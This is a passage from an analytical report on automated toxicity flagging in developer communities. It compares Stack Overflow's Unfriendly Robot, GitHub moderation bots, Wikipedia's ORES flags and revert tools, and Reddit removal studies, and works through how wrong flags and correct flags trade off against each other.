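Using three versions of the same comment could considerably reduce the number of comments needed. If a classifier flagged the non-native version of every comment it flagged in fluent English, and flagged an equal number of other comments only in their non-native version, about 155 matched comments would be enough to detect the difference. If its decisions on the two versions were unrelated, matching would not reduce the number. In the different task of detecting AI-written text, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports that more native-sounding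 vocabulary cut the average false-positive rate on non-native essays from 61% to 12%. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) reports that professional editing raised the false-positive rate for some detectors and lowered it for others.

ToxiCR wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary pull-request comments. At rates that low, detecting even a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 comments per group. A smaller experiment would have to use civil comments that are difficult to classify, such as refusals, criticism and sentences with words like "kill". It could show whether wording changes a classifier's decisions, but not how often the classifier wrongly flags an ordinary developer's comments.

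Researchers could ask developers for their first language and compare how often classifiers flag their everyday comments. The results would be harder to interpret, since newcomers who ask for help and maintainers who turn down requests write about different things. Filters that keep only English text could also exclude some second-language writers from the comparison. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on a text collection for training language models, reports that one such filter, tested on English from nine countries, recognised every document as English at a permissive threshold of 0.5. A stricter threshold could exclude some of them.

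The matched comments should include toxic ones too. A classifier that learned insults from fluent English might miss the same insult when the grammar or spelling is unusual, and a test with only civil comments would not detect this.

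## Flagging and rewriting tools in use on Stack Overflow and GitHub

The harm a wrong flag does to a developer depends on what happens next. A moderator may quietly dismiss it, or a bot may post a reprimand that the whole project can see. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, has published unusually detailed figures on a classifier used with developers, including how often moderators agreed with it.

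### Stack Overflow's Unfriendly Robot

Since 2009, Stack Overflow users with a little standing on the site have been able to flag comments. A moderator then accepts the flag and removes the comment, or declines it and leaves the comment up. *The Unfriendly Robot* (Punyon and Montrose, 2020) explains why staff at the company came to think that users were flagging too little. Moderators had accepted flags for offensiveness on 0.105% of 83.6 million comments. But when the company asked people to rate random comments, the median employee called 6.5% unfriendly, and the median moderator or user called 3.5% unfriendly. Some gap was to be expected because the raters were told to look for unfriendliness, but 3.5% is 33 times the share with accepted flags.

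Stack Overflow's developers built a classifier with ULMFiT, a 2018 method for training on little labelled text that starts from a language model trained on Wikipedia. They adapted the model to programmers' writing with a few hundred thousand unlabelled Stack Overflow comments, then trained it to separate unfriendly comments from the rest. They used every comment users had ever flagged as offensive as the unfriendly examples, and an equal number of random comments as the friendly ones.

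These labels were free, but many were wrong. Moderators had declined the flags on roughly a quarter of the flagged comments, and some of the "unfriendly" examples said little more than "Thank you". If 3.5% of random comments are unfriendly, a similar share of the "friendly" examples was also mislabeled. Punyon and Montrose noticed that when the classifier's output differed from the label, the classifier was sometimes right.

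The classifier was 85% accurate on a test set in which half the comments were unfriendly. That would not have been accurate enough for the live site, where wrongly flagging 15% of friendly comments would have produced more than 600,000 false alarms in the first seven months of the robot's second version. The company therefore had its community team handle the flags for a few weeks and adjusted the threshold based on the team's decisions.

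| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In service | 11 July to 13 September 2019 | From 13 September 2019 (figures to April 2020) |
| Comments posted | 1,715,693 | 4,251,723 |
| Robot's flags | 15,564 | 35,341 |
| Robot's flags upheld | 6,833 (43.9%) | 25,695 (72.7%) |
| Users' flags for unfriendliness | 4,870 | 11,810 |
| Users' flags upheld | 2,942 (60.4%) | 7,523 (63.7%) |

The robot only proposed flags, and moderators made every decision. They declined more than half of the flags from version 1. After the robot was retrained, they upheld its flags more often than those from users.

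It is unclear what happened to the robot after April 2020, and Stack Overflow does not appear to have published later figures. In 2022, Miller and colleagues wrote that the site's tools included bots that report toxic comments to moderators, but they relied on another study for this and didn't name the bots.

### What the upheld share measures

The upheld share is the number of accepted flags divided by the number of all flags. It equals precision only if every accepted flag was on an unfriendly comment. Punyon and Montrose concede that moderators accepted some flags because the comment deserved removal for another reason. If that was true of one accepted flag in ten, version 2's precision was about 65%, not 73%.

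A moderator who looks at a comment only because the robot flagged it may also be more likely to find fault with it. The figures also combine all writers. If users flag comments out of impatience with clumsy English, a classifier trained on those flags could learn to do the same, and moderators who shared that impatience would uphold its flags.

Any given comment was unlikely to be wrongly flagged. Moderators declined 9,646 of version 2's flags, or about one for every 440 comments on the site, compared with about one for every 200 under version 1.

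The share of flags that moderators upheld doesn't measure recall, because moderators never saw the comments that nobody flagged. Ratings of random comments allow a rough estimate. If 3.5% of comments are unfriendly, version 2 caught about 17% of them, and if the employees' figure of 6.5% is right, it caught about 9%. The raters may have been too strict, in which case recall was higher.

Punyon and Montrose also report a "detection factor" of 4.4 for version 2, meaning that moderators removed 4.4 times as many comments with its help as they would have on users' flags alone. The calculation assumes that users would not have flagged more comments without the robot, but readers have no chance to flag a comment that is removed quickly.

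They also report that people and the robot together found 7.4 times as much unfriendliness as people had found historically. Part of that rise came from users' own flags rather than the robot. In August 2018, the site introduced a separate flag for "unfriendly/unkind" comments alongside one for abuse (Stack Overflow, 2018). By the time of version 2, users' flags were leading to the removal of 0.18% of comments, compared with 0.105% before.

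Stack Overflow also used the robot to evaluate a wizard it had introduced to help people write better questions. It ran the robot on the comments that followed and found that use of the wizard was associated with 5% fewer comments overall but 20% fewer unfriendly ones. This use doesn't require flagging anyone. It also depends less on classifying each comment correctly, because the robot's errors largely cancel out if it makes the same kinds with and without the wizard.

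### Bots that reply in public on GitHub

The best-known moderation bots on GitHub reply directly to the person who wrote the comment. *Nip it in the Bud* (Hsieh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them. When Sentiment Bot's classifier flags a comment, the bot posts a reply that the maintainers wrote in advance, with a link to the code of conduct. Safe Space uses a toxicity model from Google's TensorFlow and posts a comment asking the writer to make changes. Both replies appear publicly in the thread.

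According to Miller and colleagues, bots like these typically rely on a general-purpose classifier such as Perspective, which had trouble with words like "dummy" and "kill" in code reviews. Any bot that still uses Perspective will need a new classifier when Jigsaw closes the service at the end of this month.

Few projects use moderation bots, and a count of installations would overstate how many chose to use one. Hsieh and colleagues began their study by writing to the owners of repositories that had a moderation bot. Most had little experience of moderation and had the bot because they had copied a template project that included it.

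PeacemakerBot, which also uses Perspective to flag comments, offers the writer up to three new wordings. Gomes and colleagues designed it to post a notice in the thread with a link to a private dashboard, where the writer can accept a suggestion, edit it or reject them all. If the writer's own revision still scores too high after a second attempt, the bot marks the comment "Needs Attention" and takes no further action. The bot also runs its own suggestions through Perspective. When none passes after several tries, it shows the last three anyway, so a developer can receive a suggestion that Perspective would flag.

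Six students tested PeacemakerBot in laboratory sessions of about half an hour, and all said they would recommend it. However, the researchers had put at least one uncivil comment into every scenario, so the test could not show how developers react when the bot mistakenly flags a civil comment.

GitHub leaves most moderation to people. Miller and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it offered moderation tools but no automation, and in September 2025 Gomes and colleagues still found no built-in mechanism for preventing incivility. In December 2025, Imran and colleagues wrote that most proactive moderation in open source was manual. There is no sign that GitHub added a toxicity classifier in 2026, but the evidence is the lack of an announcement, not a statement from the company.

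### What maintainers think of automated moderation

Hsieh and colleagues interviewed 14 maintainers and moderators from ten projects with between a few hundred and more than 80,000 GitHub followers. Half had used or considered automated moderation, but most had no such tool installed. The interviewers introduced Sentiment Bot in the interviews, so many answers concern a bot the interviewee had never run. The interviews also predate current language models. They are good evidence of what puts maintainers off but poor evidence of how often a bot makes mistakes.

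False alarms came up repeatedly. When the founder of a firmware project told a user not to worry about "a rubbish feature" that the team had already fixed, Sentiment Bot reacted to the word "rubbish". The project's moderator found such mistakes funny and was happy with the bot overall, but others were less relaxed. One called false positives "a distraction", and another said that the team had learned to ignore a different bot, which posts reminders on inactive issues. If maintainers also learn to ignore a moderation bot, they will miss its correct flags.

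One moderator suggested that a bot might react to phrases that non-native English speakers had not meant to be rude. In *Nip it in the Bud*, Hsieh and colleagues also describe a request that could be too polite. They quote a moderator who used to ask people to "please consider" editing a hurtful comment. Americans understood this as an instruction, but the moderator said that in Israeli culture it is perfectly acceptable to consider the request and answer no. A bot that gave everyone the same preset reply would have the same problem.

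Maintainers also doubted that a bot could recognise passive aggression or take into account a quarrel that began in a private chat. Some feared that a project that polices words too eagerly would put off even people who agree with its aims. The founder of a storage project that used alex, a program that looks for insensitive wording, dismissed that worry and told critics to come back if the program made them give up more than 15 words a year.

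The sharpest disagreement was over whether a tool should contact contributors directly. One maintainer would not consider any tool that "directly communicate[s] with the contributor, because we value every single one". Another liked that a bot "depersonalizes the intervention", since a reminder from a program may feel less like an attack than one from a colleague, and expected it to help people who had slipped up in good faith but do nothing about trolls. A third, from a very large project, predicted that people would post every offensive word they could think of just to see the bot respond.

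The same moderator from the very large project also made the strongest case for acting on toxicity, arguing that when an entitled comment goes unanswered, other users conclude that entitlement is acceptable. This moderator would "rather lose a person forever" than let the community see toxic behaviour go unchallenged. The argument assumes that the person lost has behaved badly. When a bot has misread a comment, the project risks losing someone, and onlookers learn at most to avoid a flagged word such as "rubbish".

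*Nip it in the Bud* reports that a moderator wanted a private alert with adjustable sensitivity, and was willing to judge a bot's flags as long as only maintainers saw them. Stack Overflow's robot works similarly.

### Warning the writer before posting

A tool can also show its flag only to the writer, while they can still change the comment. Mishra and Chatterjee built a prototype for the chat service Slack that uses ChatGPT to detect toxic text and suggest a politer version, but they did not report testing it with users. In a test on GitHub comments, the underlying model caught nearly all the toxic ones, but half of its flags were wrong. If only 1% of a team's messages were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, about seven in eight suggestions would concern harmless messages, and people would probably soon stop reading the suggestions.

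Other researchers have trained smaller models to rewrite comments. Md Shamimur Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2024) adapted the language model T5 to rephrase uncivil review comments. Anindya and colleagues object that this model doesn't explain what was wrong with the original comment and doesn't work in real time, and they designed ToxiShield to do both. In its explanations, ToxiShield assigns each flagged comment to one or more of 11 types of toxicity.

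To train the rewriting model, Anindya and colleagues needed pairs of toxic and civil comments with the same technical content. No such collection existed, so they had GPT-4o rewrite their 10,120 toxic comments and trained Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, to imitate the results. The smaller model can't be expected to preserve technical details that GPT-4o dropped.

| Measure | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|
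| Style transfer (is the new version civil?) | 95.27% |
| Fluency | 97.03% |
| Content preservation | 67.07% |
| Combined score | 84% |

The combined score matches the harmonic mean of the other three, so two excellent scores partly hide a mediocre one. Content matters most in a code review, because asking for the wrong change, however fluently and courteously, is worse than asking rudely for the right one.

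Scores like this usually measure how similar two texts are, so 67% does not mean that a third of the technical information was lost or that a third of the rewrites were useless. Even an ideal rewrite would score below 100%, because deleting an insult makes the text less similar to the original. A rewrite that drops the word "not" could still score very well. To find out how many rewrites are safe to post, researchers would have to show developers both versions and ask whether the requested change is the same in both.

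Ten professional developers used ToxiShield for two weeks and then answered a questionnaire about its usefulness and ease of use. They generally liked it and found it easy to use, but rated it lower on saving time and handling its own errors.

The trial can show that the extension is usable, but not that it makes discussions more civil. It had no comparison group, and toxicity is too rare for so small a test. If each of the ten developers wrote ten comments a day for ten working days, and 0.74% were toxic (the share ToxiCR flagged on GitHub), the whole trial would have contained about seven toxic comments. Ten people's opinions are also weak evidence of what developers in general think. All ten could plausibly be satisfied with a tool that a quarter of developers dislike.

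*Did Gerrit's Respectful Code Review Reminders Reduce Comment Toxicity?* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) examined reminders that Google built into Gerrit, a code review tool. According to Gomes and colleagues, the reminders had little effect, and toxicity sometimes went up. Suggesting a specific rewording might work better than a general appeal to be respectful, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

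### Who sees the flag and who can overrule it

| Tool | When it acts | Who sees the flag | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow's robot | After posting | Moderators | Moderators, before anything happens to the comment |
| Sentiment Bot, Safe Space | After posting | Everyone in the thread | Nobody until the reply is public |
| PeacemakerBot | After posting | Everyone in the thread | The writer can reject the suggestions, but the notice is already public |
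| Slack prototype | Before posting | The writer | The writer |
| ToxiShield | Before posting | The writer | The writer |

The same classifier can do much more or less harm depending on which row of this table describes its use. Moderators declined 8,731 flags from the first version of Stack Overflow's robot in about two months, and the harm was mostly the time they lost reviewing them. If the robot had replied in public like Sentiment Bot, it would have posted 8,731 rebukes under comments that moderators saw no reason to remove.

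Private warnings are the gentlest on people who have done nothing wrong, since they lose only a few seconds. But a writer who means to be cruel can ignore them, so a project that wants to deal with deliberate abuse needs someone else to see the flag. Sending it to a moderator first seems the best compromise where moderators have time. Version 2 of the robot produced about 170 flags a day, which a site with many moderators can handle. That would be too many for a project with one volunteer, though an ordinary project would have far fewer comments to check.

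*Timely Feedback and Toxic Communication* (Au-Yeung and Liu, 2025) is a registered randomised trial that could show whether a reminder sent after a toxic message has a different effect when others can see it. The trial runs on an unnamed code-sharing platform. Every hour, a general-purpose classifier called Detoxify scans for toxic messages, and GPT-4o checks the ones it flags. The first time someone sends a message that both classify as toxic, the trial randomly assigns that person to a private reminder, a public reminder or no reminder. The researchers planned to recruit up to 500 people per group between October and December 2025 and to follow their tone and activity for six weeks. They have not yet posted results in the trial registry.

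In the registered design, no person checks whether the messages were toxic. The results will therefore average over writers who deserved the reminder and writers who did not, and the two groups may well react differently. Raters could separate the groups by labeling the messages afterwards, without knowing which reminder each writer received.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes a tone-monitoring agent that would "regulate the sentiment" of review comments and work alongside another agent that reviews the code. The proposal doesn't specify who would see the agent's decisions or how a reviewer could contest them. Regulating sentiment is also a risky way to address toxicity, because a useful review often consists mainly of bad news. The agent would watch review comments for attacks on the author of a change, so it might not help a reviewer whom the author insults.

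### Moderators who write toxic comments themselves

Leaving the decision to a human moderator is only as reliable as the moderator. Rahman and colleagues studied a group of 16 people who had each been active in ten or more toxic conversations. Two of the researchers read the 540 comments that the group had written in those conversations. Fifteen of the 16 were administrators (people with permission to change a project's code) whom the researchers found both moderating and writing toxic comments.

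One administrator closed a pull request that had not followed the project's template, writing "I don't enjoy being a guinea pig". Another answered a user's technical concern by asking whether they had ever written a parser (a program that analyses the structure of text), then disparaged their competence.

The finding does not show that most administrators behave this way, because the researchers picked these people for repeatedly appearing in toxic conversations, and someone who answers more strangers will meet more hostility. The study also doesn't report how many of the 540 comments were toxic, so someone who wrote one toxic comment counts the same as someone who wrote many.

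Workload probably explains part of the pattern, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The 16 are said to have taken part in an average of 10,005 issues, while the most active of them took part in 3,734. An average can't exceed the maximum, so 10,005 is presumably the total. In that case, roughly 2.4% of their conversations were toxic, three times the rate in the whole collection. Selecting people for their many toxic conversations would by itself raise their rate.

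Even so, the 16 took part in a quarter of all the toxic conversations in the study. An administrator who receives the flags could dismiss those on their own comments, or uphold a mistaken flag against someone who has just annoyed them. A second moderator is the obvious safeguard, but the projects that most need one may not have one. The 21 projects with the highest rates of toxicity had a median of one administrator, compared with 23 in busy projects with little toxicity. Small projects have fewer administrators for many reasons, so this doesn't show that adding moderators reduces toxicity.

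Larger projects have built checks on moderators' decisions. One moderator told Hsieh and colleagues that the team invites people to ask a different moderator for a second opinion, "because we get it wrong". In another project, the moderation team reports its actions every week to a higher committee. Members of that project get a chance to edit a comment before moderators step in, but moderators can deal with an outsider's comment as they see fit. If a classifier wrongly flagged a comment there, a regular contributor would have a chance to explain, but a newcomer might not.

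## Wrongly flagged contributors: evidence from Wikipedia and open source

A newcomer whose civil comment a bot has flagged may leave without arguing about it. If people write less or leave because they fear a sanction, researchers speak of a chilling effect. The case that toxicity classifiers have one rests on a chain of claims:

1. The classifier flags some harmless comments.
2. The writer finds out.
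3. The writer takes the flag as a rejection.
4. The writer then contributes less, or leaves.
5. Other people see the flag and become more careful about what they write.

Researchers have measured wrong flags many times, at rates from below one in 1,000 pull-request comments for ToxiCR to about one in seven conversations for ToxiShield. Whether the writer finds out about the flag depends on how the project has set up the tool. No published study appears to have followed software developers after a wrong flag to see whether they kept contributing. Au-Yeung and Liu's trial of reminders comes closest, but it doesn't separate wrongly flagged people from the rest.

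*Nip it in the Bud* cites research in which contributors reacted negatively even to automated encouragement. This hints that they would also dislike an automated suggestion that they had been rude, but it does not show that they would leave a project over it.

The chain also matters much less if the classifier is accurate. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one in 20 wrongly flagged people leaves. ToxiCR would wrongly flag eight or nine of 10,000 harmless pull-request comments, so a project would lose one contributor for roughly every 24,000 harmless comments. ToxiShield would wrongly flag about 1,370 of 10,000 harmless conversations, and nearly 70 people would leave.

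### Good-faith newcomers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the best place to look for such losses because its contributors are volunteers, it has used automated quality control since 2006, and it keeps a public record of nearly every edit. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) tried to explain why the number of active editors on the English edition fell after peaking at 56,400 in March 2007.

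Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and anyone else can revert the edit, which restores the earlier version. Some programs revert edits automatically. ClueBot NG, which uses machine learning, reverts more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Other programs, such as Huggle, show a person one suspicious edit after another, and the person approves or rejects each with a click.

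A rise in reverts could mean more vandals were arriving. To rule this out, the researchers drew 100 new editors at random from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters who couldn't see the dates read each person's first session of edits and sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people who meant well but were not productive, and people who made valuable contributions. The researchers called the last two groups "desirable newcomers". A newcomer counted as having stayed if they edited again between two and six months later.

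| Desirable newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Stayed | 25.6% | 11.7% |

The share of newcomers who were desirable hardly changed after 2006, so a decline in their quality can't explain the fall in retention. But each half-year's sample contained only about 80 desirable newcomers, so the number who stayed fell from about 20 to nine.

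Halfaker and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much a revert changed the odds of staying, allowing for the year, the number of edits in the first session and a few other factors. Among the 1,708 desirable newcomers, a revert went with 39% lower odds of staying. If the person reverting had used one of the tools, the odds were lower by a further factor of nearly nine, but that estimate is extremely uncertain (p = 0.047), and the data are compatible with a further reduction of anywhere from 3% to 99%. In a sample of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, reverts made with a tool went with roughly half the odds of staying that other reverts did. That estimate is far more precise, but the sample includes vandals, whose departure was no loss to Wikipedia.

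Reverts in the first session explain at most about a quarter of the decline in the share of desirable newcomers who stayed. If every desirable newcomer who had an edit reverted had left for good, and everyone else had stayed at the same rate in both years, the rise in reverts would have cut that share from 25.6% to 22.3%. It actually fell to 11.7%. Deleted articles, later reverts, warning messages and causes unrelated to rejection may also have contributed.

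Even the link between reverts and leaving may not be entirely causal. The regression groups well-meaning but unproductive newcomers with valuable ones. The unproductive ones presumably had more edits reverted and may have been less likely to stay anyway.

These results should also be applied to classifiers with caution because many of the reverted edits did break a rule. The raters had the impression that most of these newcomers had misunderstood the community's norms. A developer whose polite question is flagged because it contains the word "kill" has not misunderstood anything, and might find the flag easier to dismiss or more unjust.

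The study's most useful finding for software projects may be how often newcomers got an answer when they objected to a revert. By custom, a Wikipedia editor who disagrees with a revert raises it on the article's discussion page. In 2010, editors who had reverted by hand answered 56% of the newcomers who did this. Users of Twinkle, a tool that adds shortcuts to the ordinary website, answered 53%, while Huggle users answered 7%. Another 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot reverted them, but none of the major bots had a way to reply. The study didn't test whether an answer would have kept these newcomers editing, but the difference between Twinkle and Huggle suggests that a tool's design affects whether objections are answered.

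### How flags influence the people who review them

Projects often hope to avoid such losses by having a person check each flag. This works only if the reviewer judges the comment independently of the flag, and there is unusually good evidence from Wikipedia on whether reviewers do. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) examines a system that displays coloured flags beside recent edits on 23 language editions. A machine-learning model called ORES scores each edit by how likely it is to be damaging. An edit that passes one of three thresholds gets a flag reading "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging", and human editors decide whether to revert it.

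The thresholds are arbitrary, so an edit just above one should be about as good as an edit just below it. If editors revert the edit just above much more often, the flag is the likely reason. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, gives stronger causal evidence than Halfaker's regression, though only for edits near a threshold. The table shows the estimated chance that someone reverted an edit on English Wikipedia.

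| Whose edits | Flag | Just below the threshold | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Maybe damaging | about 6% | about 17% |
| Everyone | Likely damaging | about 25% | about 47% |
| Everyone | Very likely damaging | about 73% | about 80% |
| Unregistered editors | Likely damaging | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered editors | Likely damaging | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Registered, without a user page | Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 18.1% |
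| Registered, with a user page | Maybe damaging | 4.0% | 7.4% |

On Wikipedia, the mildest flag tripled the chance of a revert for edits of nearly the same quality. Some of this increase is intended, since the flag draws attention to edits that nobody would otherwise have checked. But a flag in a code review may similarly lead a moderator to find fault with a comment they would otherwise have passed over.

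The researchers mainly wanted to know whether flags made the treatment of editors fairer. Wikipedians tend to be suspicious of people who edit without an account. When borderline edits had no flag, editors reverted those by unregistered people about twice as often as similar ones by registered people. When the edits were flagged as "likely damaging", the two groups were reverted at almost the same rate. The flags narrowed the gap by making reverts more likely for both groups, especially for registered editors.

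The results for user pages, Wikipedia's version of profiles, point the other way. Editors without one are mostly new, and the "maybe damaging" flag hurt them far more than it hurt editors with one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that biases in ORES might explain this, since the model scored edits by people without a user page somewhat too harshly. Its bias against unregistered editors was stronger, but the flags may have counteracted an even stronger human prejudice against them.

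To find out whether the additional reverts were deserved, the researchers counted how often a third editor undid them. For unregistered editors, the "likely damaging" flag slightly lowered the share of reverts disputed in this way, from 3.08% to 2.81%. The researchers take this as evidence of fewer unfair decisions, but the total number of reverts rose by half, so the number of disputed reverts would have risen from about ten to about 14 per 1,000 borderline edits. A third editor who can see the flag may also hesitate to undo the revert, which would make the flagged decisions look fairer than they were.

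TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest replacing fixed thresholds with a list sorted by score, so that attention is proportional to the likely damage. Their model is Huggle, the tool whose users answered only 7% of the newcomers who objected. A sorted list may distribute attention more fairly, but it doesn't make reviewers explain their decisions.

### Removals and explanations on Reddit

Evidence from the discussion site Reddit is less gloomy. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million cases between 2021 and 2025 in which a moderator or bot removed content and left the user a message about it. They compared how much each user posted before and after. They scored self-censorship from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that a user's posting fell to about 16% of its earlier level.

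People cut back least after a removal by a bot, more when an individual moderator signed the message, and most when it came from an anonymous account shared by the moderation team. This seems to contradict the idea that automation makes rejection worse, but everyone in the data got a message about the removal, whereas many Wikipedia newcomers who asked for a reason never heard back. Bots may also deal with more routine matters, such as a missing tag in a title. The study is observational, so it can't show that the same person would have reacted differently to a different sender.

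Longer explanations in the message were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. A wrongly flagged comment fits neither case because its writer has broken no rule, and a long explanation of an offence that never happened could easily make matters worse.

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions. After moderators removed a comment, its writer broke fewer rules, used less toxic language and participated more. Once the researchers accounted for the effects of having posted a bad comment and of time passing, only the drop in rule-breaking held up as an effect of the removal. Moderation can therefore improve behaviour without a visible collapse in participation, at least when the comment deserved removal. Neither Reddit study separated deserved removals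 from mistaken ones.

The evidence on whether onlookers become more cautious is even more indirect. Zhou and colleagues cite research on chilling effects in which people held back because they perceived enforcement, though they had not been sanctioned themselves. Nobody seems to have tested this in a code project by comparing what bystanders write before and after a public flag.

### How far code projects resemble Wikipedia

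Wikipedia and open-source projects both depend on volunteers who can leave. In both, an established group judges newcomers' first attempts in public, and there are far too few people to check all the material. These similarities make it plausible that unexplained automated rejection would drive some newcomers away from a code project.

The Wikipedia percentages should not be applied to flagged developer comments, because the two situations differ too much. A revert removes a person's work, while a flag on a comment's tone leaves the proposed code in place. A revert is more like a maintainer closing a pull request without explanation. Developers are also used to programs that report faults in their work, and may dismiss one more automated warning.

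However, a toxicity flag concerns a person's conduct, unlike a failed software test, which concerns the code. Many developers use their GitHub accounts as a public record of their work, so a visible accusation of rudeness could reach employers. Paid contributors can't simply leave, but they might write shorter reviews or stop raising objections, which a count of departures would miss. These considerations support different conclusions, and no data show which is stronger.

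### Toxicity also drives people away

Switching off a classifier to protect people from wrong flags leaves others exposed to abuse, and the evidence that abuse makes people leave is stronger than the evidence that wrong flags do. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) examined all 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. It counted comments as toxic if they scored at least 0.8 on any of six Perspective attributes.

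For each editor who had received a toxic comment, they counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before and after it. They did the same for similarly active editors who had received an ordinary comment, and then calculated

change = (after toxic − before toxic) − (after ordinary − before ordinary)

On English Wikipedia, editors lost an average of 1.2 more active days after a toxic comment than after an ordinary one. This difference ranged from 0.3 days on the Italian edition to 1.9 on the French one.

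Averages like these don't show the people who never return. Newcomers who got a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than others. On English Wikipedia, 53% of people make a second edit. If the ratio applied at that point, toxic comments would reduce this to about 29%, or 24 fewer newcomers in every 100.

Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a toxic comment may be part of a wider quarrel, which could itself make an editor leave. Blocking is another possible confounder, because vandals attract abuse and administrators block them. The study matched editors in the comparison group by activity but not by behaviour, so some of those counted as leaving may have been blocked. Perspective's errors probably work in the opposite direction, since mislabelled comments in the researchers' simulations mostly made the effect look smaller than it was.

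People's own accounts support the statistics. Smirnov and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians in which 20% of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5% said they had stopped altogether. The 5% figure is probably too low, because people who had left for good were unlikely to fill in the survey.

In open source, Miller and colleagues cite research showing that people consider how friendly a project's discussions are when deciding whether to join, and that unfriendly maintainers deter newcomers. A community leader who quit recalled being told that the work required a "tough skin". Many important projects have only one or two volunteer maintainers, so losing one person to abuse can leave software that others rely on with no one to fix it.

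Such harm may affect women more than men. When practitioners surveyed by Gunawardena and colleagues imagined receiving destructive criticism, women reported less motivation than men to keep working with the reviewer. Nearly a quarter of respondents said they had received inconsiderate negative feedback in the past year, and more than half had received negative feedback too vague to act on. The study recorded how people expected to feel about an imaginary review, so it can't show how many women leave after a real one.

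In a study of GitHub pull requests, Sarker and colleagues found that people who had previously written toxic comments were more likely than others to become targets themselves. Some of the contributors whom abuse drives away may therefore have been abusive too.

The evidence that abuse drives contributors away is stronger than the evidence that wrong flags do. People say that abuse made them stop, and a very large comparison suggests the same. No survey or comparison has looked for harm to wrongly flagged developers, so that harm may not be small. The number of people affected also matters, and a poor classifier can produce dozens of wrong flags for every correct one.

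### How many wrong flags a correct one has to justify

Suppose that a correct flag does an amount of good b and a wrong flag an amount of harm h. With C correct and W wrong flags, flagging does more good than harm if C × b is greater than W × h, or

b / h > W / C

The break-even point is W / C, the number of wrong flags for each correct one. At a toxicity rate of 0.76%, 76 of every 10,000 GitHub conversations would be toxic. With the error rates reconstructed for ToxiShield on whole conversations, the classifier would flag about 26 of those 76 and about 1,355 of the non-toxic conversations. To break even, a correct flag would have to do more than 50 times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

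Better classifiers need far less justification.

| Classifier and text | Share of flags correct | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiShield, whole conversations | about 2% | 52 |
| Miller's detector, GitHub issues | 17% | 5 |
| Stack Overflow's robot, version 1 | 44% | 1.3 |
| Stack Overflow's robot, version 2 | 73% | 0.4 |
| ToxiCR, pull-request comments | about 89% | 0.1 |

The Stack Overflow figures are the shares of flags that moderators upheld, and the definitions of toxicity differ from row to row. Even so, the figures vary so widely that arguing for or against automated flagging in general makes little sense. ToxiCR could do more good than harm even if each wrong flag did several times as much harm as a correct one did good.

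About 50 wrong flags for each correct one might be acceptable if a wrong flag does far less harm than abuse. The Wikipedia figures give a rough idea of how much less. If each correct flag saves one person from the average loss on English Wikipedia, 1.2 active days, the 26 correct flags save about 31 days. The 1,355 wrong flags would cancel this out if one in 43 of the people wrongly flagged stayed away for a single day on which they would otherwise have contributed.

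That assumption favors the classifier, since a flag raised after the insult may prevent nothing, and a moderator might have noticed the insult anyway. But the calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else who reads the abuse, and the distress of people who carry on working. A threat or a racist attack can do more damage than a count of active days would show, and a project might reasonably accept many wrong flags to catch one.

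The sum also treats all harm as interchangeable, although wrong flags mostly harm different people from those whom correct flags protect. If non-native or terse writers received a disproportionate share of the wrong flags, which is plausible but untested, the sum could show a net benefit even as the project lost contributors it particularly wants to keep.

### Adding a reviewer, or telling only the writer

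Human review improves the ratio by removing wrong flags before they reach contributors. Rahman and colleagues needed about 16 hours to check 1,874 conversations. At that speed, a moderator would review ToxiShield's 1,381 flags in just under 12 hours and find up to 26 toxic conversations, or one every 27 minutes. Reading all 10,000 conversations would take about 85 hours and find one every 67 minutes, but it would also find the 50 that ToxiShield misses.

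How often the moderator recognises a wrong flag matters most. The figures below assume that the moderator upholds 90% of correct flags.

| Wrong flags dismissed | Wrong flags left | Correct flags left | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no review) | 1,355 | 26 | 52 |
| 80% | 271 | 23 | 12 |
| 95% | 68 | 23 | 3 |
| 98.3% | 23 | 23 | 1 |

A moderator who is right about 95% of harmless conversations would still sanction three innocent people for every guilty one. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that seeing the flag makes that accuracy harder to reach. A project could reduce the flag's influence by mixing flagged conversations with an equal number of unflagged ones and not telling the moderator which are which. This would double the reading to about 24 hours, which is manageable for a large team but not for a lone volunteer.

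Private warnings make each wrong flag less harmful. The browser extension by Anindya and colleagues warns only the writer, before anyone else has seen the comment. To use invented figures, suppose that such a warning does one hundredth of the harm of a public rebuke, and that half of the people about to post something toxic heed it. The good done by correct flags then falls by half and the harm done by wrong ones by 99%, so the break-even ratio drops from 52 to about 1.

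Some people respond to advice they see while writing a post. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports an experiment on Reddit in which such guidance reduced automated removals by 35%, although moderators removed about as many posts as before.

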